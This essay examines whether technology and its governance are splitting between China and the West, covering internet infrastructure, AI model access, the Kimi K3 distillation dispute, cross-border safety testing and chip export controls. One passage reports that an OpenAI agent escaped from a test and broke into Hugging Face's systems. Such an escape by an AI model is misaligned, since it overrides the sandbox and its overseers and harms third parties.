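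So far, only the government network has clearly gone from discussing tests to running them across borders, and the tests were among allies. Rivalry with China does not fully explain this limited progress. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that earlier this year Anthropic and OpenAI discussed stress-testing each other's public models and came close to an agreement, but did not reach one. The two companies are based in the same city and subject to the same laws, and any paying customer could already use the models.

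## How far internet infrastructure has split

If separate technology leads to separate forums, the effect should appear first on the internet. China has filtered its connections to the rest of the world for over 25 years, far longer than anyone has restricted AI chips or models, so the bodies that run the internet have had plenty of time to divide. Some commentators think the network itself has already split into Chinese, Russian and Western internets. Whether they are right depends on which layer of the network they mean and what they count as a split.

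### Two ways to define a split

Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter (2016), in *Internet Fragmentation*, a paper for the World Economic Forum, distinguish three kinds:

- **Technical:** conditions in the underlying infrastructure stop systems from fully exchanging data, or stop the internet from working consistently everywhere.
- **Governmental:** government policies prevent or limit some uses of the internet to create, distribute or obtain information.
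- **Commercial:** business practices do the same.

Drake and colleagues give 28 examples of internet fragmentation. The governmental ones include blocking websites and requiring companies to store data locally, and the commercial ones include services that show different content in different countries. The 12 technical examples include office firewalls, hotel Wi-Fi and the awkward coexistence of two versions of the internet's addressing system, and few of them involve national borders. The paper lists rival domain name systems, which could produce truly national internets, only as a possibility. Drake and colleagues describe the technical cases as fragmentation "of" the internet and most of the others as fragmentation "on" it.

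Milton Mueller uses a much stricter test in *Internet Fragmentation Exists, But Not In the Way That You Think*, a summary of his 2017 book *Will the Internet Fragment?*. He counts only a division into incompatible protocols as fragmentation, and he saw no sign of one. The internet has always consisted of separately run networks that decide what to connect to and what to let through. They form one internet because they all use the Internet Protocol (IP), the rules for addressing and forwarding packets of data. Mueller uses the term "alignment" for governments' attempts to make a still-connected network fit their borders, which he finds in Germany, Australia and the United States as well as in authoritarian countries.

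Mueller's definition makes his conclusion rather easy to reach. By his test, the internet would be intact even if every government blocked every foreign website, as long as packets kept the same format. He also has a cause to promote. In *States, Governance, and Internet Fragmentation*, Hill recommends Mueller's book but calls it a tract for "popular sovereignty in cyberspace", a form of governance Hill considers utopian.

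The broader definitions of fragmentation are more useful for someone in Shanghai who wants to read a blocked newspaper. Mueller's narrower definition is better for predicting what happens to technical meetings, because engineers have to agree on protocols and addresses but can leave decisions about websites to each government. The internet can also split at one layer and stay whole at another. Drake (2017) warned against treating fragmentation as all or nothing.

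### Cables, addresses and names

The United States has caused much of the split at the physical layer. It refused landing rights to the Pacific Light undersea cable, which Google and Facebook had planned to run from Los Angeles to Hong Kong, because one partner was a Hong Kong company with Chinese capital (Mueller, 2020). Google and Facebook eventually used the cable to reach Taiwan and the Philippines instead. American pressure also helped the US company SubCom win the contract for a cable between Singapore and France over a Chinese competitor. In August 2025 the Federal Communications Commission adopted a presumption against licensing new cables for applicants controlled by China or another "foreign adversary".

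These restrictions affect who builds cables, who owns them and where they come ashore. An email from Los Angeles can still reach Hong Kong, because routers send it by another path. But fewer direct routes make the connection more vulnerable to accidents and sabotage.

The addressing layer is still shared. Each machine directly reachable on the public internet needs a unique address, and five regional registries hand these out in blocks. China belongs to the same registry as Japan and Australia. Networks send neighbouring networks lists of the addresses they can reach, and the neighbours pass these on. Chinese networks exchange this information with foreign ones in the usual way.

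The domain name system, which translates a name such as example.com into an address, is still shared worldwide and coordinated by ICANN. In the 2000s, some Chinese internet providers supported domain endings in Chinese characters that did not work in most of the world, which could have become a rival system. In 2010 ICANN approved the Chinese-character ending for "China" for worldwide use. This is much what Morse and Keohane would expect of a body whose members could turn to an alternative.

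Regions can share a naming system and still differ considerably in who provides their internet services. *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (Akiwate and Habib, 2024) compared web hosting, name services, domain endings and the authorities that issue security certificates across 150 countries. It found large differences between places, partly because social and political ties influence which providers websites use.

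### Filters, sovereign networks and shutdowns

The Great Firewall can interfere at three points when someone in China tries to visit a foreign website. When the user's computer asks for the site's address, filtering equipment can send back a false one before the true one arrives. If the computer already has the right address, routers can discard any packets sent there, although this may also block other sites that share the address. The equipment can also read the start of a connection, where the site's name usually appears even if the rest is encrypted, and send both ends a forged message that closes the connection. Sometimes it slows the connection until the user gives up.

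All of these methods rely on the shared protocols. A computer accepts a false address only because it comes in the standard format. Filtering has occasionally affected the shared system. In March 2010, some people in Chile and the United States received false addresses for Facebook, YouTube and Twitter because their requests had travelled to a Beijing copy of one of the domain name system's root servers. The server's Swedish operator then withdrew that copy from use.

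Russia's internet developed with many operators and many connections across the border, so there was no small set of gateways to control. The sovereign internet law, in force since November 2019, requires operators to install state-supplied filtering equipment in their networks. The regulator, Roskomnadzor, can control this equipment remotely and take over the routing of traffic in an emergency. The law also provides for a national domain name system. Officials said the law would keep Russia online if other countries cut it off.

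Roskomnadzor has mostly used the equipment to block and slow services. When it slowed Twitter in March 2021, it also slowed Reddit and Microsoft's website, apparently because the filter matched any address containing Twitter's short address, t.co, as reddit.com and microsoft.com do. The controls have since become much tighter. In 2025 and 2026 the authorities repeatedly cut off mobile internet in various regions, usually citing Ukrainian drones, while keeping a list of approved Russian sites available. In February 2026 Russia blocked WhatsApp. It has tested disconnecting a few regions from the global internet, but the country as a whole is still connected.

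A national shutdown cuts off foreign sites indiscriminately. Iran's international traffic passes through a few state-controlled gateways, so the government can close them and try to keep banks and domestic apps running on its National Information Network. It did this for about a week in November 2019. In January 2026, during mass protests, it cut most Iranians off from the outside world for weeks. Mueller argued in 2020 that nobody, not even China or Russia, really wanted a "digital island", because connections are too valuable to a modern economy. Iran has shown that a government may accept one for weeks at a time. But when the gateways reopen, Iranians return to the same protocols and address system as everyone else.

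### Measuring the network from inside China

Researchers can check directly whether packets still cross the border. *Split Skies* (Kempen, Schumann and Holz, 2026) recorded "background radiation", the unsolicited traffic that reaches any public internet address, mostly from programs that scan the network for open services. The team rented 28 virtual machines in 11 countries for 20 days in May and June 2025, 14 from the American provider DigitalOcean and 14 from China's Tencent Cloud. Seven of the Tencent machines were in mainland China. The machines logged incoming traffic but never replied to it.

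The Tencent group received about 540,000 packets a day and the DigitalOcean group about 289,000, almost all of them from scanning. One campaign from addresses belonging to Psychz Networks, an American hosting company, sent 502,000 packets to the machines, including 481,000 to the seven in mainland China. Senders can forge their addresses in this kind of traffic, so the packets may have started elsewhere. Still, the results suggest that outsiders can reach machines in China much as they reach machines anywhere.

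Low overlap between the scanning addresses detected by different monitors seems to be normal, so it may not be evidence of separate internets. The team detected 3,181 scanning addresses at DigitalOcean and 4,896 at Tencent, but only 597 appeared at both. Their earlier study compared three sets of Western monitors, and only 0.6 per cent of 941,000 scanners appeared in all three.

The researchers had more trouble renting and running the machines than receiving packets. They first tried Alibaba Cloud, which flagged their account as suspicious and then said their bank statements showed insufficient funds. On Tencent, some name lookups failed and access to GitHub, an American code-sharing site, was slow. They thought Chinese network controls were the likely cause. This fits a network that is still connected at the address level but is much harder to use for ordinary work.

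Kempen and colleagues cannot say what Chinese users can open, because their machines only recorded incoming traffic and have no record of packets that filters discarded on the way. The American machines were mostly in the West and the Chinese ones were all in Asia, so some of the differences may come from the provider rather than the region. The team also misconfigured a firewall and lost one type of traffic at Tencent. Even a perfect packet count would not show whether the two countries' engineers still make decisions together, which can only be learned by looking at the meetings.

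### New IP at the telecommunications union

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency in which governments make the decisions. In September 2019 Huawei and the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Unicom asked the ITU's standards arm to begin work on "New IP", a redesign of the Internet Protocol. According to ETNO, an association of European telecoms operators, China's industry ministry also presented the proposal, which called for the ITU to take responsibility for a "top-down design for the future network".

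Huawei said that future services such as holograms and remote surgery would need guaranteed delivery times and more flexible addresses. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that campaigned against the plan, says New IP would not have worked with existing equipment and would probably have split the internet into separate networks running different protocols. That would count as fragmentation even by Mueller's test. Some objections were purely technical. Supporters wanted delays of about a millisecond worldwide, but another ITU group pointed out that light travels only about 300 kilometres in that time.

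The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that maintains the existing protocols, sent its objections in March 2020. Huawei renamed the proposal in July without changing its substance. In December two ITU study groups declined to take it on and agreed to stop discussing it until at least March 2022. Parts of it kept reappearing under other names, and the DNS Research Federation's *Standards* found related proposals at both the ITU and the IETF as late as July 2022.

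The shared forum worked, in that engineers from many countries examined and rejected a Chinese proposal, New IP, and China kept participating. But this was a fairly easy test. Mueller dismissed New IP as "vaporware", and a company can accept defeat more easily over a protocol that hardly exists than over one it has already sold to customers.

### Reviews in New York and Doha

The UN reviews its internet policies every ten years to follow up on the World Summit on the Information Society, held in 2003 and 2005. The 20-year review ended on 17 December 2025 with the *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). In it, governments agreed that internet governance must remain "global and multi-stakeholder", with engineers, companies and civil society taking part alongside them. The Internet Governance Forum, a yearly discussion that had depended on temporary mandates,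 became a permanent part of the UN. Governments also promised to cooperate against fragmentation and called on states to refrain from internet shutdowns.

Many governments were unhappy, but none called for a vote. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025) records the United States supporting the multi-stakeholder model but objecting to references to newer UN projects, including the scientific panel on AI. Iraq, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, regretted the weak wording on economic sanctions. India wanted states to have the primary role in global decisions. Negotiators also disagreed over whether governments should have their own segment of the Internet Governance Forum, and Global Partners Digital (2025) reports that they settled on a dialogue among governments in which everyone else can participate.

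The forum has little power. It produces no binding rules, and the UN secretariat estimated that the new arrangements would need six staff posts. Iran let the resolution pass by consensus and began its January shutdown about three weeks later. ICANN and the IETF would have continued without the resolution, so its passage is better evidence that governments tolerate shared technical governance than that the UN sustains it.

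The argument continued in Doha last month, at the conference where the ITU sets its priorities every four years. Before the conference, the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) warned of proposals that could centralise control of routing and addressing in the ITU. It also opposed reopening the telecommunications treaty revised in 2012, which China and Russia signed but the United States and most European countries refused to sign.

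Despite that history, 179 of the ITU's 194 member states came to Doha and 158 signed the final documents, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The closing announcement did not explain how they had settled the disputes over internet governance, and only authorised users can read the provisional text. Pham reported in *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general* that states also re-elected Bogdan-Martin, the American who succeeded China's Houlin Zhao, with 164 of 173 votes.

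### What the oldest layer suggests

The internet's content and services have split considerably, but its protocols, its addresses and the bodies that manage them have not. China founded its own forum, the World Internet Conference, which has met in Wuzhen since 2014, but it did not leave the others. This counts against the strong version of the view that forums split when technology does, and suggests that WAICO could also grow without China leaving other forums.

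Two features of the internet's technical bodies probably helped keep rival countries at their meetings. The first is that they don't require governments to agree about what people may read, so China could filter the web and still send engineers to discuss packet formats. An AI forum limited to test methods would have a similar advantage. The second, which is harder to copy, is that a network that abandons IP loses contact with everyone else, so even bitter rivals have a reason to keep attending. If a guest piece for the Internet Governance Project is right about compatibility, AI models give rivals no such reason, and they would need a shared danger to bring them together.

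## How far platforms and AI models have split

Internet services have split much further than the network they run on. AI models have split less cleanly. American developers deny Chinese users access to their best models, but American companies build products on Chinese models.

### Search engines, WeChat and TikTok

Google had run a censored search engine in China since 2006. In January 2010 it announced that hackers in China had attacked its systems and that it was no longer willing to censor results. In March it began redirecting mainland users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong, and the Great Firewall interfered with many of their searches. Most Chinese users already preferred Baidu, a domestic search engine. Other Chinese companies also grew with little American competition. Tencent, for example, launched WeChat in 2011 and built it into an app for messages, payments and government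 services.

Several of these platform companies now build AI models, including Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba, which began in online trade and makes the Qwen models. The filter therefore helped create companies with the money, engineers and data to compete in AI. It wasn't essential for competing in AI, however, since DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund.

The United States had its own dispute over TikTok, ByteDance's short-video app. American officials feared that Beijing could obtain users' data or influence what they watched. Donald Trump tried to ban the app in 2020, but courts blocked the ban. In April 2024 Congress gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's American operations. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline, and TikTok was unavailable in the United States for less than a day. After returning to office, Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement while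 his officials negotiated a sale.

The negotiations over TikTok ended in January 2026 with a joint venture that controls American users' data and the algorithm that recommends videos to them. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15 per cent. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the legal limit, and still runs the advertising and shopping businesses. Americans and foreigners can still watch each other's videos, so the settlement separated ownership and data much more than it separated users. The deal also needed Beijing's consent, because China had restricted exports of recommendation algorithms in 2020.

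The US government could force the sale of TikTok's American business because ByteDance ran a service in the United States. It cannot do the same with a Chinese model that an American company has downloaded and runs on its own machines, because the developer has no American operation to sell.

### Who may use whose models

American developers shut out Chinese users mainly through their own terms of service. OpenAI began blocking connections from Chinese software developers in July 2024, and Anthropic extended its ban to Chinese-owned companies abroad in 2025.

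China imposes a separate barrier. Under rules in force since August 2023, a developer must submit a generative AI service to the Cyberspace Administration of China and show that it meets strict content controls before offering it to the Chinese public. The rules apply to both foreign and domestic developers, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Either barrier alone would keep Claude from the Chinese public. If Anthropic dropped its ban, it would still have to censor the model. But the Chinese rules exempt research and development that is not offered to the public, so Anthropic's terms, not Beijing's approval process, prevent a Chinese laboratory from testing Claude.

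Most foreign government bans on Chinese models are narrow. They usually cover official devices or DeepSeek's own app and leave businesses free to run the model elsewhere. Two proposals in Congress would go further, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them, with limited exceptions, including one for security research. The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models from at least ten Chinese companies, as well as "derivative models" that others have made from them by fine-tuning, merging or distillation.

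The rule on derivatives could be hard to apply. A contractor might buy an American coding tool whose maker had adapted a Chinese model two versions earlier, and the buyer and seller might both have no record of it.

### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Until June 2026, American restrictions on who could use a closed model came mostly from its developer. The Commerce Department changed that on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. One version, Fable 5, was available to the public. The other, Mythos 5, was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic restricted it mostly to vetted organisations, DW reported.

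On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm in Washington, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from its Fable and Mythos models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that it applied to foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Officials were worried that users could get round the safeguards on the model's cybersecurity abilities. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that the department had acted after warnings from Amazon and other companies. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, and that the problem was narrow and did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

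Anthropic turned both models off for everyone that evening because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But an email address and a payment card don't establish someone's nationality. Business customers were an even harder problem. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that many companies had built the models into internal tools and automated agents. A request from an American company's account could therefore come from a program working for an employee in Germany, or for a German employee in Texas. The second case could count as a deemed export. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

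Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. It may have had as much to do with Anthropic as with foreigners. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's preferred contract terms, and some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, wrote on X that he couldn't tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. He found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep the best American models from Britain.

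The department reversed itself in stages. In late June it let about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, lifted the controls on both models. His letter, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, ended the licence requirement for exports and deemed exports. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, deal with them and cooperate with the government. Lutnick said publicly that the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). Customers began to regain access on 1 July.

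Allied users lost the models when Americans did, but American organisations got them back first. A British or Japanese electricity company faces many of the same hackers as an American one, yet the early exemption covered only US organisations. This grievance was behind the "trusted partners" idea at the G7. Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, relayed a warning from the broadcaster CNBC that such restrictions might help Chinese developers.

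The order also divided colleagues in the same office. An Anthropic engineer with a Canadian passport fell under the same ban as someone in Shanghai, and non-citizen safety researchers would have been barred from the models whose safeguards needed work. Within hours, Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories would decide to go home, but the quick reversal of the order left them little time to do so. Greenberg Traurig's advice to employers may stay relevant for longer. The firm told them to work out which foreign nationals could reach the controlled models, directly or through other software, and to prepare for similar controls on other models.

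Read literally, the order would also have stopped British government evaluators from testing either model. A similar order could disrupt any joint safety work that depends on access to a closed American model, even among allies.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, the day 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot published its weights on 27 July.

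By then the White House had accused Moonshot of theft. On 22 July Michael Kratsios wrote on X that it had used a "sophisticated internal platform" to distil American models, including Fable, and had switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He also accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026).

Distillation is an ordinary technique that American companies use on their own models to make cheaper versions. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reported that Kratsios accepted that use but objected to what he called covert, industrial distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" where distillation amounted to theft.

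Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the accusation, in a statement that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry said the United States had no actual evidence, and that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly for distillation to explain them. It also claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but named none. CSET notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while calling the practice widespread in both countries. The ministry threatened to take "all measures necessary" if Washington substantially harmed Chinese interests, then asked for more dialogue on AI.

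The dates cast doubt on the accusation that K3 was distilled from Fable 5. The public could use Fable 5 from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, a total of about 18 days before K3's launch. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert concluded that Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher". Developers can add another model's answers late in training, so the timing doesn't rule out distillation. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from his company's.

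There is better evidence for the broader claim that Chinese developers rely on American models' answers. Z.AI, the Beijing company also known as Zhipu, planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but did not. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said one reason was that American safeguards against distillation had become more effective. Such safeguards would delay only developers that use American models. But this is one anonymous account, and it concerns Z.AI, not Moonshot.

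### What Washington has done since July

Despite the threats, the US government had not punished any Chinese developer for distillation by 20 November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Most of the stronger measures remain proposals.

| Measure | Latest reported position |
|---|---|
| Adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List | A panel of US agencies approved it, but in June the administration was holding off |
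| Sanctions or Entity List penalties for distillation | Threatened in July, none by 20 November |
| Bans on Chinese models in the federal government or Pentagon | Before Congress in October |
| Public disclosure by American companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion in November |
| Anthropic's new defences against distillation | In use since October |
| Licences for large amounts of advanced computing that Chinese companies rent abroad | Required since 19 November |

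One reason for the restraint is diplomacy. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration delayed the Entity List additions to avoid friction with Beijing. American industry also objected. In July, 179 AI companies asked the government not to restrict open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. Anthropic, which did not sign, opposes a blanket ban on open weights but wants measures against distillation by companies in authoritarian states. Those measures would also weaken some of its cheapest competitors.

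Developers have meanwhile acted on their own. Anthropic made it harder to extract its models' step-by-step reasoning, and it now charges for some suspicious requests even when they return nothing useful. Zhou reports that, according to Anthropic, this cut the amount of reasoning outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 per cent. The company also closed tens of thousands of accounts. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suggested that such defences could reduce the need for the government to intervene.

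These defences and the new computing rule may have more effect than the sanctions threat. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot usually has a major release about every six months, and expects the gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing.

Putting more Chinese developers on the Entity List might have less effect than its supporters expect. The list restricts what people send to a company, not what they download from it, although Axios reported that a listing would effectively cut off American access to a company's models unless users had a licence. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, yet the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated its models, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. A ban on using Chinese models in the United States would need a different legal power, such as the one the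 Commerce Department used against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, in 2024.

Some commentators expected the dispute to harm cooperation on safety. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) warned that a crackdown would undo "delicate and necessary progress" in talks with Beijing. Washington did not crack down, and in September the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents. It is therefore still unclear whether the talks could survive sanctions.

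### The House report

Congress has pressed for a harder line. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, released the findings hours after Trump returned from a warm meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

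The committees examined Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. They found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the same price. They also accuse Beijing of using open models to make foreigners dependent on Chinese technology. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, a requirement for companies to list the models in their products, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

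The chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually set up a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing, because replacing a model does not require removing physical equipment. But the chairmen are right that software is harder to trace. Someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product, and the final customer may never learn where it came from.

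Their more worrying evidence concerns security. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. NIST called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The chairmen conclude that people can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in this field. That conflicts with July's reassuring assessment of Kimi K3 and suggests that the gap varies by skill and can close quickly.

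### Chinese models in American products

The strongest evidence against a complete split is the same investigation's finding that American companies use Chinese AI models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on computers in the United States, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and DoorDash uses Kimi for some internal tasks. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

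A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne gives further examples. Thomson Reuters, the news agency's owner, uses a version of Qwen that it has substantially retrained. A US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations, even though the FBI had accused its developer of copying Anthropic's technology. In October, the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among many companies' models, were Chinese.

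OpenRouter ranks models by how many tokens, or small pieces of text, they process. Its customers shop around more than most, and large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the ranking may exaggerate Chinese models' share of the whole market. Chinese models also led Hugging Face downloads in 2025, but downloads are a poor measure of use because someone may download a model and never use it, while a single copy can serve millions of customers. Airbnb says its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models". The House committees call Chinese models widely used but admit that much of the use is hard to track. American companies therefore do depend on Chinese models, but nobody has measured that dependence well.

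Models that users can run themselves have attractions besides price. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with a closed American model, the model's safeguards treated the request as attempted hacking and blocked it. The company then ran Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on its own computers instead. Having no outside operator helped the defenders, and it would also help an attacker.

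Changes in either China or the United States could reduce this mixing. K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. In the United States, Nvidia, Meta and the start-up Reflection AI are offering open-weight models that could replace Chinese ones, and Congress has advanced a bill to promote them, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

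### Testing models across the divide

Open weights cross borders easily because they are files, whereas the developer of a closed model runs it as a service and can refuse access to a whole country. US export controls also generally exempt published software, so an American who posts open weights online doesn't need to check the nationality of everyone who downloads them.

Running the file still requires suitable hardware, since K3 would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per parameter. A government evaluator or a large university can get that hardware much more easily than it can persuade a foreign rival to grant access to a closed model.

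American evaluators therefore have more access to Chinese models than Chinese evaluators have to American ones. CAISI, the US government's testing institute, published five reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and August 2026. In one test, a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Britain's institute had tested only American systems until this year, and K3 was the first Chinese model it assessed separately.

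Access to a model's weights doesn't guarantee that anyone will publish the test results. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the Commerce Department held the findings for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do. By contrast, the American and British institutes published their K3 results within days.

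Anthropic's new defences could make the imbalance worse. Safety evaluators send a model thousands of systematic prompts and often want to read its reasoning, so their activity looks a lot like distillation. Anthropic says its detection system has a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent, but legitimate evaluators are probably among the users most likely to trigger it. Chinese evaluators could not appeal as legitimate customers, because Anthropic's terms already exclude them.

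The main drawback of testing an open-weight model is that the results can arrive after people have downloaded copies that the developer can't recall. The House committees add that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's model takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Attackers are already using such models. In September and October, a hacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese-made tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

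Evaluators therefore need to know what an open-weight model can do without its safeguards, preferably before anyone can download it. Moonshot left 11 days between launching K3 and publishing its weights. If Chinese developers made such a gap standard, foreign evaluators could use it to warn the developers about dangerous abilities. But during the gap the model would run only on the developer's servers, so evaluators would have to reveal their questions to the developer or get the weights early under an agreement.

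Chinese developers would also want to know how the results would be used. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* recommends using evaluations as evidence for restrictions on Chinese models, and would measure the models' agreement with Communist Party positions and their resistance to hacking. A developer in Beijing could hardly pass both that test and China's own content review. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* offers a better basis for cooperation because it would apply the same tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control to every capable model. It also suggests that a neutral international agency might eventually run the tests.

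The two sides could try a smaller version without creating an agency. Reflection AI released the weights of its Beam model in October, so Chinese researchers can study it as freely as Americans can study K3. They would learn less about what the American frontier can do from Beam than from access to Claude. But if laboratories in both countries ran the same tests on Beam and K3, they would find out whether they could reproduce each other's results.

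## How far chips and computing power have split

Laboratories in Beijing and San Francisco running the same tests on Beam and K3 might well use different makes of chip. The Chinese and US governments have both intervened more in chips than in any other layer of the technology stack, and separation also costs the most there. To replace Nvidia, a country must replace several other foreign suppliers too, and then persuade its programmers to change how they work.

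### What it takes to make an AI chip

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of training and running models. No country can build an advanced one alone, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026).

Engineers need design software to arrange billions of transistors on a chip and to find mistakes before manufacture. In late May 2025 the US government stopped the main suppliers from selling it to China, then lifted the restriction in early July during trade talks. The interruption was too short to stop much design work, but Chinese companies saw how much they depended on those suppliers.

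Chipmaking machines are harder to replace. ASML's most advanced ones print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has never let the company ship one to China. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older machines, so it has to print the finest layers in several passes. Each extra pass takes time and can introduce errors, which makes working chips more expensive.

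Memory is a separate bottleneck, because a fast processor sits idle much of the time if data reaches it slowly. To avoid this, chipmakers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of this memory. Huawei can therefore design a good accelerator, find a factory to make it and still lack the memory to ship it.

Even a finished chip needs programming tools. Nvidia introduced its own, CUDA, in 2007, and researchers have written AI software for it ever since.

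### American controls since 2022

US policy has mostly tightened, with two reversals.

| Date | What the United States did | Effect on Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for the fastest AI chips and for advanced chipmaking equipment | Lost Nvidia's A100 and H100 |
| October 2023 | Tightened the performance limits and covered Chinese companies' operations abroad | Lost the A800 and H800 |
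| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory | Chipmakers lost most legal supplies of it |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Lost the best Nvidia chip they could still buy |
| July 2025 | Promised licences for the H20 | Could apply to buy it again |
| January 2026 | Began to consider H200 sales case by case | Could seek a much stronger chip |
| November 2026 | Required licences for data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies | May lose much of their capacity abroad |

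The 2022 rule applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of their connections to other chips, so Nvidia designed the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the originals but had slower connections. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on about 2,000 H800s. In 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the test of connection speed, so slowing the connections no longer exempted a chip. The new package kept the China-wide licence requirement and was meant to close loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. Nvidia then produced the H20, which calculated slowly enough to comply but had fast memory, making it useful for running finished models.

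The reversals came under President Trump. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December Trump said he would also allow the H200, for a 25 per cent share. The H200 belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H20 but calculates several times faster. The implementing rule (Federal Register, 2026) limited the number of H200s Nvidia could send to China and Macau to half the number it shipped for use in the United States. It also required an independent laboratory to test every shipment and buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

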